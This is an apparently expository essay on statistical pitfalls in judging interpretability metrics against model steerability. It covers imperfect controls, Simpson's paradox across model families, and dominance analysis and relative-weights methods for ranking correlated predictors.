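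*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026), a companion paper, does report each metric's correlation with the other held fixed. It covers 170 vision models on six datasets. The outcome is how much a probe's accuracy varies when the probe sees only a random half of the embedding's coordinates. The predictors are unsupervised stability and LogME, an estimate of how well a linear probe would do on the task. With LogME held fixed, probe accuracy varies less for more stable models on five of the six datasets, with partial correlations of −0.32 to −0.51. With stability held fixed, LogME's partial correlations are −0.51 to −0.94 across all six. Raju concludes that LogME is the more consistent predictor, which the stability figures alone could not have shown.

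That paper's abstract has also changed. In the January 2026 version, Raju claimed that supervised stability predicts linear steerability at 0.89 to 0.96. In the revised version, Raju makes no claim about steering and warns that none follows from the results.

### Two noisy readings of one property

Even if both metrics survive control for each other, they may still be measuring the same thing. Suppose a single property of a model, separability, correlates with steerability at 0.90. Metrics A and B each correlate with that property at 0.90, and everything else in them is unrelated noise. Each metric then correlates with steerability at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and they correlate with each other at 0.81 too. The partial correlation of A, controlling for B, is

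$$\frac{0.81 - 0.81 \times 0.81}{1 - 0.81^2} = \frac{0.154}{0.344} = 0.45$$

B has the same partial correlation with steerability after controlling for A as A has after controlling for B. With 69 models, both would be highly significant, although neither metric contains any information about steerability beyond the property they share. Controlling for B removes only the part of that property that B captures, so A still carries information about the rest. If B measured the property perfectly, A's partial correlation would be zero.

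Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The correlation between them is 0.49. It falls to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings have a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40 per cent of their variance reflects the real temperature. In 92 per cent of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales still had a significant but spurious partial correlation with deaths.

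In the "argument for separable constructs", a researcher infers that two metrics measure distinct properties because each still predicts the outcome after controlling for the other. If both metrics actually measure the same property, each with a reliability of 0.80, and that property correlates with the outcome at 0.50, a study with 300 cases will wrongly find two properties more than 65 per cent of the time. The error rate approaches 100 per cent as the sample grows, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the correlation that remains after controlling for an imperfect measure. Collecting more models therefore won't solve this problem, although it would reduce the instability that comes from collinearity.

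In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) proved that the spurious partial correlation always shrinks when only the control's reliability improves. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the error rate peaks at moderate reliability, which might suggest that a mediocre control is worse than a poor one, but Zoh, Thomas and colleagues traced this peak to the assumption that both measures are equally reliable.

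This account can be tested against Raju's figures. Suppose that one property fully determines steering, and that stability, Fisher and silhouette are three readings of it with independent errors. A metric that correlates with the outcome at $r$ then has a signal-to-noise ratio of $s = r^2/(1 - r^2)$, and stability's squared partial correlation is

$$\frac{s_\text{stability}}{1 + s_\text{stability} + s_\text{Fisher} + s_\text{silhouette}}$$

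For SST-2 this is 12.4 / (1 + 12.4 + 3.6 + 3.6) = 0.60, so the partial correlation is 0.78.

| Task | Partial correlation Raju reports | Expected with a single shared property |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.665 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | 0.764 | 0.78 |
| MNLI | 0.620 | 0.79 |

On the two real datasets, the reported values are no higher than the single-property account predicts. On the synthetic data, the reported value is higher than predicted, but the gap is within sampling error for 69 models. The predicted value for the synthetic data rises to about 0.67 if Fisher and silhouette share most of their errors, which is plausible for two measures of the same kind.

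The account is too simple to be fully right. It implies a partial correlation of 0.41 for Procrustes alignment on the synthetic data, but Raju reports −0.09. It also assumes that the property determines steering almost completely, which seems unlikely for most behaviours. But it shows that stability could have all of its partial correlations even if it measures only what the separability metrics are also meant to measure.

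Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the relations between the underlying properties and allow for noise in the measures. A researcher with only one measure of each property has to assume its reliability, and they advise trying a range of values. The claim that stability carries a unique signal depends on how reliably Fisher measures separability. In the two-metric reconstruction for the synthetic data, stability's partial correlation would be 0.55 if Fisher's reliability were 0.90, 0.43 if it were 0.85, and zero if it were just below 0.80.

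Raju's 15 splits could show how repeatable each metric is, but repeatability alone does not establish reliability in this sense. Averaging over the splits has probably already removed most of the random error. The remaining error may be systematic, for example if a formula reacts to the overall shape of a model's embeddings. Such an error would repeat across splits and still weaken Fisher as a control.

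### Steering a probe with its own weights

The single-property account requires the outcome to follow separability very closely, and the steering test makes this likely. A logistic regression probe gives each embedding $e$ the score $w \cdot e + b$ and chooses a class by the sign. Adding $\alpha$ times the unit vector along $w$ changes the score to

$$w \cdot e + b + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

Steering shifts every text's score by the same amount, so it changes the probe's decisions exactly as moving its threshold would. No later layer of the model processes the changed embedding. On MNLI, which has three classes, steering adds a constant to each class's score.

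If the threshold moves far enough, the probe assigns every text to one class, and with two equally common classes its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A probe that starts at 95 per cent can therefore lose at most about 45 points, and one that starts at 70 can lose at most about 20. Models with better-separated classes have more accuracy to lose, so any good measure of separability should predict the outcome.

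The effect of a push of length 2 on the probe depends on the scale of the embeddings. If all embeddings have length 1, the push carries every text across the boundary, and the outcome is the probe's starting accuracy minus 50 points. If the embeddings are much longer, some texts stay on their own side, and the outcome also depends on how far the texts lie from the boundary. Raju notes that some models built for retrieval classify well but steer poorly, which suggests that starting accuracy isn't the only influence. Starting accuracy would be the obvious control to add to the correlation tables, which don't include it.

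A large fall in the probe's accuracy also may not mean good control. Raju contrasts models that can be steered with models whose geometry collapses under steering, but a collapse would lower the probe's accuracy too.

A metric and an outcome can share a component without making the result trivial. Billa's metric uses the model's output layer, and so does the outcome, which is the change in the probability of a target word. But this outcome is a real change in what the model predicts, and Billa proposes that the overlap explains the result, because steering works when its direction already points towards the target word in the output layer. The finding is less surprising in the last few layers, where little computation separates the activations from the output.

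Billa also controlled for depth, because both the metric and the steering effect increase in later layers. Across 26 layers and five concept families, the pooled Spearman correlation is 0.78, and the partial Pearson correlation controlling for layer number is 0.51, though the two aren't strictly comparable. Layer number is also an imperfect control, because the metric is zero up to layer 15 and then rises sharply, and a linear adjustment for layer number cannot remove that jump. If steering starts to work at about the same depth, some of the 0.51 could still be due to depth.

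When the outcome is a model's own answers, a property that a probe can read may not be steerable at all. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 questions, and accuracy hardly changed. Across questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002. The same code successfully steered refusal, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result.

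*Representation Without Control* (2026), which tested whether language models respond to earlier gains and losses as people do, also found that a linear readout succeeded but steering failed. Neither result contradicts Raju's correlations. Liu's probe was weak, and the study compared questions within one model rather than different models. But adding a probe's weight vector always changes that probe's own scores, so Raju's test could count steering as a success even when the model's answers stay the same.

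### What Raju's controls exclude

Raju did more to check the result than many studies of this kind, computing the metrics on one set of texts and testing the steering on another, so a few unusual texts cannot raise both at once. This protection is weaker on the synthetic task because Raju drew its 1,000 sentences from only 512 distinct ones, so many of them, perhaps half or more, probably have an exact copy in the other set. SST-2 and MNLI should not have this problem, and the correlations there are even higher. However, separate texts don't remove the overlap between metric and outcome, since a model that separates the classes well will do so in both sets.

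Raju also recomputed stability with shuffled labels, and it fell to −0.001 on all three tasks. This rules out the possibility that stability reflects a general feature of the distances that is unrelated to the labels. But any measure of class separation should fall in the same way, so the check cannot distinguish stability from Fisher.

The third control replaced the steering direction with random ones. The probe's direction reduced accuracy 10.8 times as much as a random direction on the synthetic data, 2.7 times as much on SST-2 and 1.3 times as much on MNLI. On the first two tasks, this shows that the direction matters, not just the length of the push. On MNLI, a random push produced about three quarters of the effect, yet stability has its highest correlation there, 0.974. Raju takes this as a sign that the metric works even when steering has little margin. It could equally mean that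 the metric predicts how much accuracy a probe can lose under any disturbance. Correlating stability with the fall in accuracy under random directions would help decide between these readings.

None of the three controls accounts for how closely related the models are. The 69 models come from 11 architecture families, and several are small, base and large versions of the same design. The 35 models used for SST-2 and MNLI come from seven families. Raju was right to average over the 15 splits instead of treating all 1,035 results as separate observations, but the significance tests still treat each model as independent. If each family counted as one observation, the partial correlation of 0.665 would be only borderline significant (p of about 0.05). The appropriate sample size is between 11 and 69.

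Training method could also explain much of the correlation. On all three tasks, models trained on labelled pairs of similar and dissimilar texts steered best, and models trained without labels were among the worst. Controlling for an imperfect measure of separability would not fully remove this gap between the groups, so stability could keep a partial correlation even if it predicted nothing among models trained in the same way.

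## Why can a metric point one way across all models and the other way within a family?

A panel of models usually contains groups, such as families or sets of models with the same depth. A correlation over the whole panel mixes the relation between the metric and the outcome across groups with the relation within each group, and the two can have opposite signs. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a trend in the pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups.

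### A reversal in nine models

In this invented example, a researcher measures a metric and the test accuracy of nine models, three at each of three depths.

| Depth | Metric | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 5, 6, 7 | 70, 71, 72 |
| 8 layers | 3, 4, 5 | 75, 76, 77 |
| 12 layers | 1, 2, 3 | 80, 81, 82 |

At each depth, a model with one more unit of the metric has one more point of accuracy. But across all nine models, the correlation is −0.79 and accuracy falls by 1.8 points per unit, because the deeper models have lower values of the metric and are more accurate.

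A regression can take account of the groups through indicators, variables that equal 1 for the members of a group and 0 for all other models. With an indicator for each depth, the fit is exact:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 \times \text{metric} + \begin{cases} 65 & \text{4 layers} \\ 72 & \text{8 layers} \\ 79 & \text{12 layers} \end{cases}$$

Adding the group indicators changes the metric's coefficient from −1.8 to +1. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the new coefficient depends only on the part of the metric that the indicators don't explain, which is each model's difference from its group's average. This is the same sign flip as with two metrics, except that the second predictor is now a grouping variable. Entering depth as a number would also flip the sign here, because its correlation with the metric (−0.89) is larger in magnitude than the ratio of the two outcome correlations (0.80).

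The pooled slope is a weighted average of two others:

$$b_\text{pooled} = q\,b_\text{between} + (1 - q)\,b_\text{within}$$

Here $b_\text{between}$ is the slope through the group averages, weighted by group size, $b_\text{within}$ is the coefficient with group indicators, and $q$ is the share of the metric's variance that lies between groups. In the example, the slope across all models is 0.8 × (−2.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.8. A reversal therefore needs an opposing trend among the group averages, and a weaker trend is enough when $q$ is larger. Both the trend and $q$ depend on which models the researcher puts in the panel. If the slopes differ between groups, $b_\text{within}$ is only their average, with more weight on the groups in which the metric varies most.

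### Scale and shape in a prediction contest

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a reversal of this kind in about 150 image classifiers from a 2020 contest on predicting how well networks generalize. They wanted to predict test accuracy from a network's weights alone, without any data. For each layer's weight matrix $W$, they computed the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, up to a constant, and took two metrics from them:

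- The scale metric, the log spectral norm, is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over layers.
- The shape metric, alpha, describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. In well-trained networks, the density of the large eigenvalues $\lambda$ is roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, and the metric is the average of the fitted exponents.

Bounds from statistical learning theory suggest that networks with smaller norms should generalize better. According to Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, training builds correlations into the weights, which lowers alpha, so models with lower alpha should be more accurate.

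The contest had two tasks, with six groups of networks in the first and four in the second. All networks in a group have the same depth and differ mainly in training settings such as batch size and dropout. The table shows Kendall correlations with test accuracy. A Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Models compared | Log spectral norm | Alpha |
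|---|---|---|
| Task 1, within each group | 0.41 to 0.73 | −0.55 to −0.10 |
| Task 1, pooled | Rises with accuracy | Falls with accuracy |
| Task 2, within each group | 0.01 to 0.60 | −0.87 to −0.25 |
| Task 2, pooled | Falls with accuracy | Rises with accuracy |

Within groups, alpha behaves as its theory predicts, and the norm does the opposite of what the bounds suggest. Pooling the groups in the second task reverses both trends. The pooled trends come from plots. The average rows in the paper's tables are means of the within-group values, so they can't show the reversal.

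Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale metrics capture large changes, such as depth, and shape metrics capture finer ones, such as training settings. The evidence for the claim about shape is better, because alpha has the expected sign in all ten groups, though the relation is weak in some. The claim about scale depends on the second task alone, because in the first task the norm rises with accuracy even in the pooled data. The reversal in the second task must also come from differences among four group averages, which cover only three depths (7, 10 and 13 layers) and so provide very little evidence about depth in general.

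They also tested an older metric, AlphaHat, which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue before averaging. In the second task, AlphaHat falls with accuracy both within groups and overall, so combining scale and shape removes the paradox there. But the combination fails in the first task, where the within-group correlations are close to zero in five of the six groups and 0.70, the wrong direction, in the other. In that task, higher accuracy goes with a larger norm and a smaller alpha, so the two parts of the product tend to cancel.

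### Extreme training settings

A few badly trained models can reverse a trend. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, the learning rate and the model size. The outcome was the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference. Martin and Mahoney are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent test of their theory.

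In the set where depth varied, the shape metrics fell as BLEU rose, as the theory predicts, whether the researchers grouped the models by learning rate or by amount of data. The scale metrics again tended to change in the wrong direction. Adding models trained at very high learning rates (1.5 and 2.0) made the overall trend for the shape metrics the opposite of the trend within groups, because these models had low BLEU scores and pulled the regression lines towards them.

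Yang and colleagues advise against letting such poorly trained models bias the results. This is reasonable if the metric's users will only compare well-tuned models. But a metric that needs no data is attractive mainly because people can apply it to models they know little about, which might be badly trained. Someone who downloads a model often can't check its learning rate, and excluding models for low BLEU scores would use the outcome to choose the sample.

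Their results for depth show a different problem with groups. BLEU hardly changed between four and eight layers, so models that differ only in depth had almost no variation in BLEU for a metric to predict. A weak correlation within such a group is little evidence about the metric.

### Weaker when pooled, but not reversed

Pooling models from different families often weakens a correlation without reversing it. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studied a metric of how compactly a language model's activations are arranged. The metric is minus half the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, so it rises as the activations fill a smaller volume. The table gives Spearman correlations between average score on six benchmarks and three versions of the metric, for six models from each of three families. The versions are the original and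 two of the paper's refinements. The entropy version weights each logarithm by its eigenvalue, and the smoothed version moves every eigenvalue nine tenths of the way towards the largest before taking logarithms.

| Metric | All 18 models | Qwen 2.5 | OPT | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original compression | 0.445 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Entropy version | 0.917 | 0.714 | 0.829 | 0.657 |
| Smoothed version | 0.965 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.943 |

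(Another table in the paper gives the pooled correlation of the original metric as 0.482.)

The original metric mostly tracks size. Its correlation with the number of parameters is 0.935 across all 18 models. Larger models in a family tend to be more capable, but size is a poor guide to capability across families. Zang and colleagues point out that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is less capable overall than a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion. Within the Qwen and OPT families, counting parameters would give exactly the same ranking as the metric.

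Which metric looks better can also depend on whether the models are pooled. The entropy version is far better than the original across all 18 models but worse within every family. The within-family differences are uncertain because each family has only six models, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.943.

Grouping made little difference to the correlation between interpretability and steering in a study of sparse autoencoders. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a judge model describe a feature and then predict which new texts would activate it. They also scored how well the features steered the language model. The Kendall correlation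 between the two scores was 0.298 over all 90 autoencoders and averaged 0.250 within groups.

The 0.250 is only partly controlled. Wang and colleagues say they varied one attribute while matching the others, but the group sizes show that they matched only one attribute at a time. For example, each architecture's group has 18 autoencoders, which span all three language models and all six sparsity levels. Differences between language models could therefore still produce or hide a correlation within that group.

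The averaged correlations also vary widely, with 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders (about 50 active features per token) and −0.22 among those with about 520. Interpretability may predict steering only when few features are active, but each of these groups has just 15 autoencoders and none of the negative correlations is significant.

### Reward scores in 23 languages

Full reversals still appear in recent work. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models, which score other models' responses, so the outcome is an evaluator's score rather than a generating model's behaviour. Four reward models scored the same responses in 23 languages, and languages with less training data tended to get higher scores. The paper tested whether this could be explained by how unlikely each response was under the base model, measured as its summed negative log-likelihood.

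They related surprise to score across the averages of the 23 languages, and also within each language, using a separate regression on 100 responses. The table shows four of the 16 combinations of reward model and task category.

| Reward model and category | Spearman correlation between languages | Languages with a significant positive slope | Languages with a significant negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|
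| URM, hard chat | 0.50 | 0 | 23 |
| Skywork-Llama, hard chat | 0.55 | 0 | 16 |
| Skywork-Gemma, reasoning | −0.66 | 23 | 0 |
| BTRM, hard chat | 0.86 | 23 | 0 |

On hard chat, URM gives higher scores to languages whose text is less predictable to the model, but within each language it gives lower scores to less predictable responses. Skywork-Gemma shows the opposite pattern on reasoning, with lower scores for less predictable languages but higher scores for less predictable responses within a language. For BTRM on hard chat, the relationship has the same direction across and within languages.

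The reversal for URM also affects R-squared. Surprise alone accounts for 9.7 per cent of the variance in the individual scores and language indicators alone for 3.2 per cent, but together they account for 16.6 per cent, more than their sum of 12.9. As in the earlier cases of suppression, the opposing trends partly cancel unless the regression includes both surprise and the language indicators.

The metric probably measures different things between languages and within a language. All languages carry the same content, so a difference between their averages reflects how unfamiliar the language is to the model. Within a language, the responses differ, and Zhou and colleagues interpret the resulting variation as difficulty of content. But a summed log-likelihood grows with every token, so the variation may largely reflect response length. If so, the two slopes estimate different relations and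 need not agree.

### When the groups disagree with each other

Indicators give each group its own baseline but assume a single slope for all of them. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a common slope exists for coding agents. Their predictors are features of an agent's run, not interpretability metrics, and the outcome is whether the agent fixed a software issue. They collected 64,380 runs from 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with one of 43 frameworks that supply its tools and workflow. They measured how each feature related to success separately for every configuration with enough successes and failures.

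Runs with fewer turns were more successful in 111 configurations and less successful in four. But a lower error rate went with success in 47 configurations and with failure in 48, and the average effect of error rate was almost exactly zero.

Noise alone would produce about the same even split if error rate had no relation to success in any configuration. The split is therefore not direct evidence that the same signal plays opposite roles, though Ma and colleagues treat it as such. Their better evidence is $I^2$, which estimates the share of the variation between the configurations' effects that is not due to sampling noise. For error rate it is 69 per cent, so the effects do seem to differ.

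It is less clear why they differ. The framework accounts for 64 per cent of the real variation in the effect of turns, compared with 10 per cent for the language model's family. For error rate, the framework accounts for 36 per cent, but randomly shuffled framework labels account for 33 per cent on average because there are so many frameworks. A user therefore can't yet rely on an agent's framework to interpret its error rate. A regression with one slope for all configurations would give a coefficient near zero, which might describe few of them.

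### Choosing a model or tuning one

Martin and Mahoney note that the pooled and within-group associations are often both correct, and that which one to use depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the invented table, someone choosing among all nine models with only the metric to go on should pick the model with the lowest value. Someone comparing training settings for eight-layer models should prefer a higher value.

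The pooled relation suits the first user only if the candidates resemble the panel, with a similar mix of groups. If the user also knows each candidate's group, the regression with indicators predicts better. However, it can't make predictions for a family missing from the panel, because it has no baseline for that family. The user must then rely on the pooled relation, and how far to trust it depends more on the number of families than on the number of models. The 18 models in the compression study provide only three family averages.

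For tuning, the within-group relation matters, and it should come from models that differ in the same way as the user's options. A relation found among models that differ in batch size may not hold among models that differ in training data. If the relation varies between groups, as it does for error rate among the coding agents, the user needs data from their own system. Interpreting the within-group slope as the effect of changing the metric requires the same causal assumptions as for any other coefficient.

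The steering studies differ in which of these questions they address. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed correlations separately for each of six models, so their results help a user decide which behaviours to steer in a given model, but not which model is easiest to steer. Raju compared whole models on a fixed task, so the correlations could hold across models even if the same metric did not predict which concepts steer well within any one model.

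## What does dominance analysis measure, and where does it fail?

How much a metric adds to a regression depends on which other metrics are already in it. Dominance analysis therefore fits a regression for every possible combination of the metrics and compares what each one adds across all of them. David Budescu introduced the method in *Dominance Analysis* (1993), and researchers in psychology, ecology, medicine and business have used it or closely related methods to rank correlated predictors. No study appears to have applied it to interpretability metrics, so the case for using it on them rests on work in other fields.

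### Every combination of predictors

The procedure has three steps:

1. Regress the outcome on every possible subset of the metrics and record each R-squared.
2. For each metric, and each subset that lacks it, calculate how much R-squared rises when the metric joins.
3. Compare these increases between metrics.

*A Primer on Dominance Analysis* (2024) illustrates this with 15,000 simulated cases and three predictors. X1 and X3 correlate at 0.60, X2 and X3 at 0.30, and X1 and X2 at 0.10. The three predictors together give an R-squared of 0.833. The table shows the increases in R-squared, calculated from the primer's values.

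| Already in the regression | Adding X1 | Adding X2 | Adding X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.478 | 0.326 | 0.607 |
| X1 | | 0.254 | 0.207 |
| X2 | 0.406 | | 0.406 |
| X3 | 0.078 | 0.125 | |
| Both of the others | 0.101 | 0.148 | 0.101 |

Budescu's original definition of dominance was strict. In 2003, Razia Azen and Budescu added two weaker versions, which gives three levels:

- **Complete dominance:** one predictor adds more than the other to every subset that contains neither of them.
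- **Conditional dominance:** one predictor adds more on average at every subset size. For X1, the averages are 0.478 when it enters first, 0.242 when it enters second and 0.101 when it enters last.
- **General dominance:** one predictor has the higher overall average, taken over these averages. The values are 0.274 for X1, 0.221 for X2 and 0.338 for X3.

*Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis* (Luchman, 2024) explains that complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but not the reverse. In the table, X1 has general dominance over X2. It doesn't have complete dominance, because X2 adds more than X1 once X3 is in the regression (0.125 against 0.078). It doesn't have conditional dominance either, because X2 adds more than X1 when each enters last.

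The primer's conclusion that X2 clearly contributes the least is true of the overall average, but X2 adds the most to R-squared when the other two predictors are already in the model. A researcher who dropped X2 because it ranked last would lower R-squared by 0.148, while dropping either of the others would lower it by only 0.101.

A ranking based on complete dominance avoids this problem. Luchman predicts the fuel economy of 32 cars from their number of cylinders, transmission type and number of carburettors. Cylinders add more than either of the others in every comparison, and transmission always adds more than carburettors, so the order is the same whichever of the three a researcher already has.

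### How general dominance divides R-squared

Most applications report general dominance, because it gives each predictor a single number. For metric $j$ out of $p$ metrics, the formula is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{S} \frac{1}{\binom{p-1}{|S|}} \left[ R^2(S \cup \{j\}) - R^2(S) \right]$$

The sum runs over all subsets $S$ of the other metrics, including the empty one, and $|S|$ is the number of metrics in $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of that size, so each size has the same total weight. We can get the same result by adding the metrics one at a time, recording how much metric $j$ adds, and averaging this over all possible orders.

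The values that dominance analysis assigns to the metrics always sum to the R-squared of the full regression. They are Shapley values, which in game theory divide a joint payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible coalition. Here the players are the metrics and the payoff is R-squared. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces how researchers in several fields independently arrived at the same index. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had proposed it in a 1980 textbook, and many statisticians call it LMG after them.

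In the running example, A alone explains 0.36 of the variance in steerability, B alone explains 0.16, and together they explain 0.378. Each metric can enter first or second, so the values are

$$D_A = \frac{0.36 + (0.378 - 0.16)}{2} = 0.289$$

$$D_B = \frac{0.16 + (0.378 - 0.36)}{2} = 0.089$$

B's general dominance is 0.089, almost a quarter of the explained variance, so its negative coefficient (−0.22) doesn't mean it is a bad predictor. But 0.089 is the average of the variance B explains by itself (0.16) and the variance it explains beyond A (0.018), and does not measure either one separately.

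General dominance also has no sign, so it can't show whether steerability rises or falls with B. In the dispute over Whisper's decoder, the published correlations give phrase frequency a general dominance of 0.0004 out of a total of 0.017. That value doesn't show whether the effect of phrase frequency is masked or redundant.

With two metrics, dominance analysis gives the same ranking as their squared correlations with model behaviour. The difference between the two general dominance values equals the difference between the squared correlations, here 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, however strongly the metrics correlate with each other. So dominance analysis doesn't make the ranking more stable either. In the earlier case with 35 models and two metrics that correlate at 0.95, the general dominance values are 0.41 and 0.38, and their order reverses in the same 27 per cent of samples as the order of the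 coefficients.

With three or more metrics, the dominance ranking can differ from the ranking by correlation. Take the earlier metrics C and D, which are uncorrelated with each other and each correlate with steerability at 0.50, and metric E, which correlates with both at 0.60 and now correlates with steerability at 0.55. E is the best single metric, but general dominance ranks it last, at 0.136 compared with 0.186 for each of the others, because it adds little once C and D are in the model. E adds 0.303 to R² when it enters first and 0.009 when it enters last. These conditional averages are worth reporting alongside the overall average.

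### Running the analysis

With $p$ metrics, dominance analysis needs $2^p - 1$ regressions: 15 for four metrics, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. A computer can fit a thousand small regressions very quickly, so computing time is no obstacle for a typical panel of interpretability metrics. Khan and colleagues measured how much held-out R-squared changed when they left out each of their three metrics in turn. They would have needed only three more regressions, one for each metric alone, to complete a dominance analysis.

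Researchers usually estimate sampling error in dominance analysis with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on many samples drawn with replacement from the original cases. Grömping found that bootstrap intervals for LMG can be too narrow. In some simulations they missed the true value up to about twice as often as intended, so an interval meant to miss it 5 per cent of the time might miss it 10 per cent of the time.

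*A Primer on Dominance Analysis* advises treating a difference between two predictors as insignificant if their intervals overlap. This is too strict, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. It is better to calculate the difference in every resample, or to count how often the ranking stays the same. When the cases are language models, the resampling should draw whole families instead of single models.

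A predictor can also receive a large percentage of the explained variance when the regression fits poorly. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), which related the language of short texts to students' health, used dominance analysis on nearly 3,000 observations. For one outcome, academic language received 36 per cent of the explained variance, but this was only 0.14 per cent of the total variance because the regression explained almost none of it.

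#### Outcomes that are not continuous

Dominance analysis also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a coding agent fixed an issue, if the researcher replaces R-squared with a measure of fit that suits logistic regression. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, set out requirements for such a measure. It should be zero without predictors, never fall when a predictor is added, and have a maximum of one. It should also be interpretable on its own, as R-squared is in linear regression.

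They recommend a version of R-squared based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For linear regression it equals the ordinary R-squared. For a yes-or-no outcome it equals McFadden's index, which is

$$1 - \frac{\log L_\text{model}}{\log L_\text{null}}$$

where $L_\text{model}$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted regression and $L_\text{null}$ is the likelihood under a regression with only an intercept. Using the raw log-likelihood would rank the predictors in the same order, but the values would add up to the improvement over the intercept-only regression, not to the log-likelihood itself. (*Propensity Inference* (2026) subtracts this baseline before splitting a log-likelihood between two groups of experimental factors.) Software already covers many of these cases. The R package by Bustos Navarrete and Coutinho Soares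 (2025), *dominanceanalysis*, handles logistic regression and also hierarchical regressions, which suit models grouped into families.

R-squared on held-out data fails the first condition, because adding a useless metric can make predictions worse. In the regression by Khan and colleagues, adding the nearest-neighbour metric to the other two lowered this score by 0.028. Dominance analysis still works with such scores, but some of the resulting values may be negative, and they then make little sense as shares of a whole.

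#### Relative weights

When there are too many metrics to fit a regression to every subset, researchers often use relative weights, which Jeff Johnson proposed in 2000. The method replaces the metrics with uncorrelated variables that are as close to them as possible, measures how much of the variance in the outcome each new variable explains, and divides that variance among the original metrics.

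For A and B, which correlate at 0.80, call the new variables $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. They explain 0.356 and 0.022 of the variance in steerability. The squared correlation of each new variable is 0.8 with its own metric and 0.2 with the other, so the relative weights are

$$0.8 \times 0.356 + 0.2 \times 0.022 = 0.289 \quad \text{for A}$$

$$0.2 \times 0.356 + 0.8 \times 0.022 = 0.089 \quad \text{for B}$$

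These are exactly the general dominance values. Chang and Chen (2025) point out in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* that general dominance and relative weights always agree for two predictors but generally differ for three or more. The difference can be small. If three metrics correlate with one another at 0.90 and with the outcome at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, general dominance gives 0.224, 0.154 and 0.125, and relative weights give 0.218, 0.161 and 0.123.

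Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that the derivation of relative weights is conceptually flawed and that researchers should stop using them. Chang and Chen reply that the original derivation doesn't matter if the weights are treated as an approximation to general dominance. This defence is reasonable, but the accuracy of the approximation then has to be tested empirically, and Chang and Chen found weaknesses in the existing evidence. One influential simulation from 2004 could generate impossible correlation matrices and covered only a limited range of correlation patterns and outcomes.

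Relative weights compress the differences between metrics when most of the metrics' variation lies along one common direction. Chang and Chen (2026) call this distortion the levelling problem in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*. An older alternative, the Green–Carroll–DeSarbo measure, passes the credit back using regression coefficients instead of correlations, but it tends to be biased towards the predictors with the highest VIFs, even before anyone has looked at an outcome.

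The 2026 paper corrects a bias in the older measure. The bias comes from the table of proportions that divides each new variable's credit among the metrics. Each new variable's proportions sum to one, so all of its credit is assigned, but the proportions going to a single metric may sum to more or less than one. The correction rescales the table repeatedly until both sets of sums equal one. In simulations where one direction dominated the metrics, the corrected measure often came closer to general dominance than relative weights did. With ten metrics or fewer, though, there is little reason to use any approximation.

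### Near-copies split their credit

Suppose A explains 0.36 of the variance in steerability and an independent metric C explains 0.25. General dominance gives them 0.36 and 0.25, so A ranks first. Now the researcher adds an exact copy of A. In half of the possible orders A comes before its copy and adds 0.36, and in the other half it comes after and adds nothing. The values become

| Metric | Without the copy | With the copy |
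|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Copy of A | | 0.18 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 |

C now ranks first, although nothing about A, C or steerability has changed. With a second copy, each version of A would get 0.12.

Interpretability researchers rarely include an exact copy of a metric, but they often compute several versions of one idea. Raju compared supervised stability with two measures of how well classes separate, Fisher and silhouette. In the reconstruction from the published correlations for the synthetic task, stability and Fisher have a joint R-squared of 0.882 (for ranks). General dominance divides this almost evenly, with 0.446 for stability and 0.436 for Fisher. If silhouette were a perfect copy of Fisher, adding it would change the values to 0.329 for stability and 0.277 for each of the other two. Stability would then have a clear lead only because its competitor appears twice. Silhouette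 isn't a perfect copy, but it is similar enough to Fisher that some of this effect is likely.

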